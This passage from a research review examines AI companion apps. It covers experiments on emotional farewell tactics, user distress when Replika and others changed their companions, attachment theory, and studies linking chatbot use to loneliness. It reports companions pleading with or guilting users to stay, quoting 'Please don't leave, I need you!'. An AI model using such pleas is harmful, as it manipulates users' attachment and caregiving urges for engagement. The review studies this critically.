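If users abandon apps that beg or threaten, companies have a commercial reason to drop those lines, but much less reason to drop subtler hooks. De Freitas suggested to Karpas that regulators might therefore define which imperceptible tactics are acceptable. American lawmakers have mostly focused on disclosure. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI and to remind minors of it regularly (Bennett School, 2025). It also requires suicide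 prevention protocols. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected in the same programme that nearly all users already know they are talking to an AI, and that knowing it does not change how they respond. De Freitas's experiments support her second point, since the tactics worked even though every participant knew that Jessie was an AI.

### When the company ends the relationship

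In February 2023, under legal and regulatory pressure, Replika removed erotic roleplay. Users could still talk to their companions, but many felt they had lost them. De Freitas and colleagues compared Reddit posts from before and after the change, and did the same for OpenAI's switch to GPT-5 in 2025. De Freitas reports that both updates provoked a backlash, but that Replika's users expressed more sadness, used more language suggesting poor mental health, and more often described the companion's personality as gone altogether.

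Angry customers exaggerate, so the team also asked Replika users how they would feel if they lost their companion or other things, such as a favourite app, a voice assistant or a car. Users expected to mourn the companion more than any of the other technologies, and only the loss of a pet scored higher, although they did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing the companion than by the other losses. This is better evidence of attachment than the Reddit posts, because the users separated grief from annoyance. But they were predicting their feelings, which people often do badly.

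In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern across many apps. They catalogued 30 times between 2023 and 2026 when a company shut down, altered or restricted a companion. For 19 of these, they analysed about seven million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to allow for background trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. Expressions of loneliness did not rise overall, though they increased more when a change cut off the features that sustained the relationship.

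The study probably overstates how much distress a typical change causes. Do and colleagues included a change only if it cut off users' access completely or had provoked a documented negative reaction, so they selected for upset users. They also measured whole forums, so a rise in grief may mean that members felt worse or that grieving members posted more that week.

Half of the 30 changes were made in the name of safety or regulatory compliance, so measures meant to protect users can also distress them. Character.AI banned open-ended chats for under-18s to protect them, and some found the ban very distressing. In *“Death” of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) expect more such endings as protective laws spread, and say that no platform has deliberately designed for them. Advance warning may help. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less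 loss when they knew beforehand that an immersive AI interaction would end, especially if they were strongly attached.

### Attachment, caregiving or addiction

Psychologists developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. De Freitas argues that companion users show the four standard signs of attachment. They keep the companion close, and some leave Replika open while they work. They are distressed when they lose it. They turn to it for comfort, which is how he interprets the drop in loneliness in his experiments. They also use it as a secure base, a source of confidence for dealing with the rest of life. He calls companions "hyper" attachment objects because they combine qualities that people, pets and celebrities rarely offer together, such as constant availability, apparent empathy and freedom from judgment. In one survey, Replika users felt closer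 to their companion than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users ranked their chatbot below every human relationship.

De Freitas calls a second mechanism caregiving capture. When a companion pleads with the user to stay, it appeals to the urge to look after someone in distress. A user who leaves then gives up a source of comfort and also abandons a creature that seems to need them. De Freitas says this side of companionship has been largely overlooked, but Turkle has been describing it since the 1990s. He also writes that companions engage this urge "uniquely", though his own comparison table lists pets and people as engaging it too.

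De Freitas's experiment offers little support so far for caregiving capture. Of the five tactics, the purest appeal to care ("I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!") produced the fewest extra messages and the shortest stay. Guilt did not explain any of the tactics' effects. De Freitas reasonably answers that people feel little responsibility for a bot they met 15 minutes ago. He predicts that such pleas will work better as attachment grows, and that users who feel responsible for their companion will see less of other people. If he is right, companions could displace human company even for users who don't find it disappointing, because they would be giving the companion care they might have given a friend.

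There is little evidence for a secure base, which De Freitas calls the most tentative of the four signs. That evidence includes the Flourish trial, but the app urged students to contact other people. Researchers also dispute whether heavy chatbot use can amount to an addiction. Critics of the label point out that there is little evidence that users suffer serious consequences or become unable to function. Others worry that too much caution about the label will leave real problems undiagnosed. The research is fragmented, and settling the dispute will take questionnaires designed for AI and more long-term studies and experiments.

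"Attachment" seems a fair word for what some Replika users feel, since they expect to grieve if they lose the companion and rank it above their friends. Grief and daily conversation aren't enough to show addiction, because people also grieve for pets and talk to their spouses every day. An addiction should crowd out other people, whereas a secure base should make it easier to approach them. Researchers can't distinguish the two from a farewell experiment or a week of Reddit posts.

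## Loneliness and dependence over months of use

Researchers have to follow users for weeks or months to find out whether AI companions crowd out other people or make them easier to approach. Several teams have now done so, but in most of their studies people chose how much to use the chatbot, which makes the results hard to interpret, whether they suggest harm or benefit.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

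The best-known trial came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, producing more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned each person a way of communicating with the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any topic). They measured loneliness, socialising with real people, problematic use and emotional dependence, which means needing the chatbot for emotional support and being distressed without it.

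Neither assignment had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. The first version of the paper reported some advantages for voice over text, but the revised version does not. With about 330 people using each mode, a simple comparison of two modes would have had roughly a 70% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.2, so a large effect of voice is unlikely, at least within a month.

However, people who chose to use the chatbot more ended the month lonelier and more dependent, whichever group they were in. The team did not randomly assign the amount of use, so this finding doesn't show that heavier use caused either outcome. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week has more time and more reason to talk to ChatGPT, and will probably be lonelier in the fourth week whatever the chatbot does. The link with dependence is even harder to interpret, since needing a chatbot is a reason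 to use it a lot. To test the effect of heavy use, the team would have had to randomly assign some people to use the chatbot for five minutes a day and others for an hour. Everyone in the trial also had a chatbot, so we can't tell whether they were better or worse off than they would have been without one.

Some evidence suggests that emotional conversations build attachment. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, researchers encouraged 89 people to use Copilot, Gemini, Pi or ChatGPT socially and emotionally for five weeks, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. Attachment to AI rose with the encouraged use. But people can be attached to something without being distressed when they go without it, and participants encouraged to confide in a chatbot could easily have guessed what the researchers were interested in.

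### Does the loneliness come first?

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tried to establish whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. Dunn was also the senior author of the trial in which students talked to Sam. This time she and Folk surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months, without assigning them anything to do. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey, but only 979 answered all four. Each survey asked how emotionally isolated people had felt over the past four months and how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company. Between 26% and 30% of people reported some such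 use in any one survey.

Researchers usually make a two-way estimate of this kind with a pair of equations. Suppose that two of the surveys took place in January and May:

loneliness in May = a × loneliness in January + b × chatbot use in January

chatbot use in May = c × chatbot use in January + d × loneliness in January

The terms a and c account for people's tendency to stay much as they were. If b is positive, then among people who were equally lonely in January, those who used chatbots more were lonelier in May. If d is positive, then among people who used chatbots equally in January, the lonelier ones used them more in May. More careful versions compare each person with their own average over the year, so that someone who has always been both solitary and fond of computers does not count as evidence of an effect.

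Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. Even small increases in use made a difference, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

The evidence that isolation leads to more chatbot use is much stronger than the evidence that chatbot use leads to more isolation. When Folk and Dunn replaced the single question about isolation with a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but those who used chatbots more did not go on to feel significantly less connected. The broader measure may change too slowly to show an effect within four months.

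The single question may also have created a link that isn't there. Suppose two people give the same answer in January, but one is generally more isolated and just had a good week. Isolated people use chatbots more, so the heavier user is more likely to be the one whose answer was too cheerful. By May the good week has passed, and the heavier user reports more isolation. Chatbot use would then predict loneliness even if it had no effect. The more reliable measure is less prone to this error, and it showed no significant link.

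Events between surveys could also distort the results. Folk and Dunn allowed for moving house, breaking up, starting a relationship and becoming a parent, but not for the early months of a depression or a close friend who gradually stops calling. Either could lead someone to use a chatbot before their loneliness peaked. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. It is decent evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots, but only suggests that chatbots make them lonelier.

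### A year on Character.AI

If companions do make people lonelier, the most obvious way is by displacing human company. To look for this effect, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed American users of Character.AI twice, about a year apart. They asked how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how readily they confided in them. They measured wellbeing with six questions on satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. In the second survey, they also asked how much time people spent with others in person each day.

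People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people, and those who spent less time with other people had lower wellbeing. Both links were weak, at around 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. To estimate how much chatbot use lowers wellbeing by reducing human contact, the team multiplied the two figures and got about 0.02. On that estimate, someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would lose about 0.02 standard deviations of wellbeing this way, a tenth of a small effect.

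Even that estimate assumes that chatbot use reduces contact, which the study cannot show because the team measured contact only once, at the same time as chatbot use. People may have turned to Character.AI after losing touch with their friends during the year. Once the team allowed for earlier wellbeing and current use, use at the first survey had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later. When the researchers replaced current use with simulated measures of use during the intervening year, the link with wellbeing weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey.

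Only 439 of the original 1,182 people answered the second survey. Most of the losses occurred because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website that had recruited them. But intensive users and people with higher wellbeing were also less likely to return, so the second survey may have missed some contented heavy users. The team applied a statistical correction, but it can't fully make up for losing 63% of the sample.

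The study is more informative about how use develops. A quarter of those who returned had stopped using chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their relationship with chatbots in companionable terms rose from 173 to 217. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start were also more likely to use them for companionship a year later, whatever their original purpose, so some people evidently come to use chatbots for companionship without having sought it.

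### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can test displacement more directly by taking the chatbot away. Dora Zhao, who also worked on the Character.AI study, did this with colleagues in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the team checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for lapses.

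Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, half the size of a small effect. That group also reported more frequent in-person contact (by 0.18 standard deviations) and more social support (by 0.10), and the difference in daily contacts grew over the two weeks. Emotional state, general wellbeing and time spent working did not change significantly.

This is the best evidence so far that AI can displace human company, but it concerns assistants, not companions. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up only about 3% of the topics in their conversations. Some wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. A companion might displace more contact, because it offers what a friend offers, or less, if its users had nobody to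 ask.

The people who gained most from stopping were those who had held ChatGPT accounts the longest, not those who used it most each day. This does not quite fit the idea that AI displaces other people simply by using up hours in the day. Long-time users may have gained more because they had got out of the habit of asking anyone else.

Participants knew whether they had given up AI for one day or two weeks, and they reported their own loneliness and most of their social life. The bonus for complying was $80 in the two-week group and $5.71 in the one-day group. People who have just gone two weeks without AI may notice and report conversations they would otherwise have overlooked. The researchers had the comparison group give up AI for a day partly to reduce the effect of participants' expectations, but a day without AI is a much smaller sacrifice than two weeks.

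The bonus may also help explain why 86% of the 14-day group completed the trial's final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were busy and sociable, their absence would make that group look lonelier than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after reweighting the results to account for the unequal dropout, but reweighting could correct only for differences they had measured.

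Two weeks after the trial, the gap in loneliness was 0.16. The apparent growth from 0.10 is well within the margin of error, and only about 70% of the original participants answered. It is a little puzzling that the benefit lasted, because the 14-day group said they were using AI less than the others, but the usage records that some of them shared showed no significant difference. The group may have kept up contacts they made during the fortnight, or people with something good to report may have been more likely to answer the last survey.

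### Who gains and who loses

An average effect close to zero could hide large benefits for some people and large harms for others. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues looked for such differences in a single survey of 1,131 Character.AI users (*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, 2025; published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026). About 12% said companionship was their main reason for using the app. They had lower wellbeing than other users, by about the same margin as single people had lower wellbeing than people with partners.

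Heavier use overall was associated with higher wellbeing, but this is weak evidence of benefit, just as the first result is weak evidence of harm. The questionnaire on heavy use asked, among other things, whether people were proud to tell others that they used chatbots, and confident, cheerful people may be more likely to say yes. The link also disappeared when the team instead analysed chats donated by 237 of the participants.

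The gap in wellbeing was wider among companionship users who used chatbots intensively or confided in them a lot. This result depends on the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main purpose. When the researchers instead classified people by how they described their relationship with chatbots, which put about half the sample in the companionship group, neither pattern was significant. The donated chats suggest that people who already had low wellbeing may have confided more, which would explain the link without chatbots causing harm. Of the conversations in which people disclosed most, 61% dealt with emotional distress and 18% with suicidal thoughts. Diyi Yang, who led the research, told Stanford University (2026) that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", but one survey cannot show that engaging with AI caused their loneliness.

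In the survey, people with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and they confided in them more. But companionship use was associated with lower wellbeing to much the same degree however many close ties people had, and the team's statistical comparison favoured no difference by more than six to one. A common fear is that isolated people bear most of the risk. They may be more exposed to whatever risk there is, but the survey gives no sign that the same use is worse for them.

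Another of the survey's results even points the opposite way. People with more close ties had higher wellbeing, but less markedly so among intensive users. Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefit people get from their friends. But the same result also means that heavy use was most strongly associated with higher wellbeing among people with few friends. The data give no reason to prefer the first, more pessimistic interpretation.

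Two studies from Asia give some support to the hopeful view. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, especially if they had weaker human connections. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among very lonely people. These are the groups that Dunn thought companions might help. But the Guangzhou researchers questioned people only once and did not draw a random sample. The users may have been less lonely because they were healthier or better educated, or had a grandchild who set up the chatbot. Among them, those who were more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier. Dependence may be harmful,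 or the loneliest people may just need the chatbot most.

In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 British and American adults who used AI socially into five groups by how close they felt to it, how useful they found it and whether they thought it had feelings. The group that felt closest to AI was also the least lonely, averaging 2.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for those who treated AI most like an object. This seems to contradict the idea that deep attachment to a machine goes with isolation, but the closest group contained only about 30 people, and group membership explained just 4% of the variation in loneliness. Its members also gave AI almost the highest possible score for usefulness, so they may tend to answer most questions enthusiastically.

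Loneliness is also hard to measure in people who are devoted to an AI. On the UCLA scale, they rate how often they lack companionship. Someone who talks to an AI companion every evening might truthfully answer "hardly ever" without having seen a friend in weeks. The score would not show whether the companion had relieved that person's loneliness or, as Turkle fears, led them to settle for less, so studies that also measure contact with people are more useful.

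Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, try to explain why outcomes differ so much. They interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, recruited through a Chinese-language online community, and concluded that a companion intensifies whatever emotional state the user brings to it. Because the AI offers little resistance, someone who is recovering might gain confidence from it, while someone in despair might sink further. All 30 were still in their relationships, so the interviews provide little evidence about people who tried an AI partner and left.

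The amplifier idea is plausible, but it can explain any outcome unless researchers measure people's emotional state before they start using a companion. If it means that the loneliest people should do worst, the evidence offers little support. The studies in Guangzhou and Japan found the most favourable associations among people who were lonely or had little human company, and lonelier participants in the three-week Replika trial did not report larger effects.
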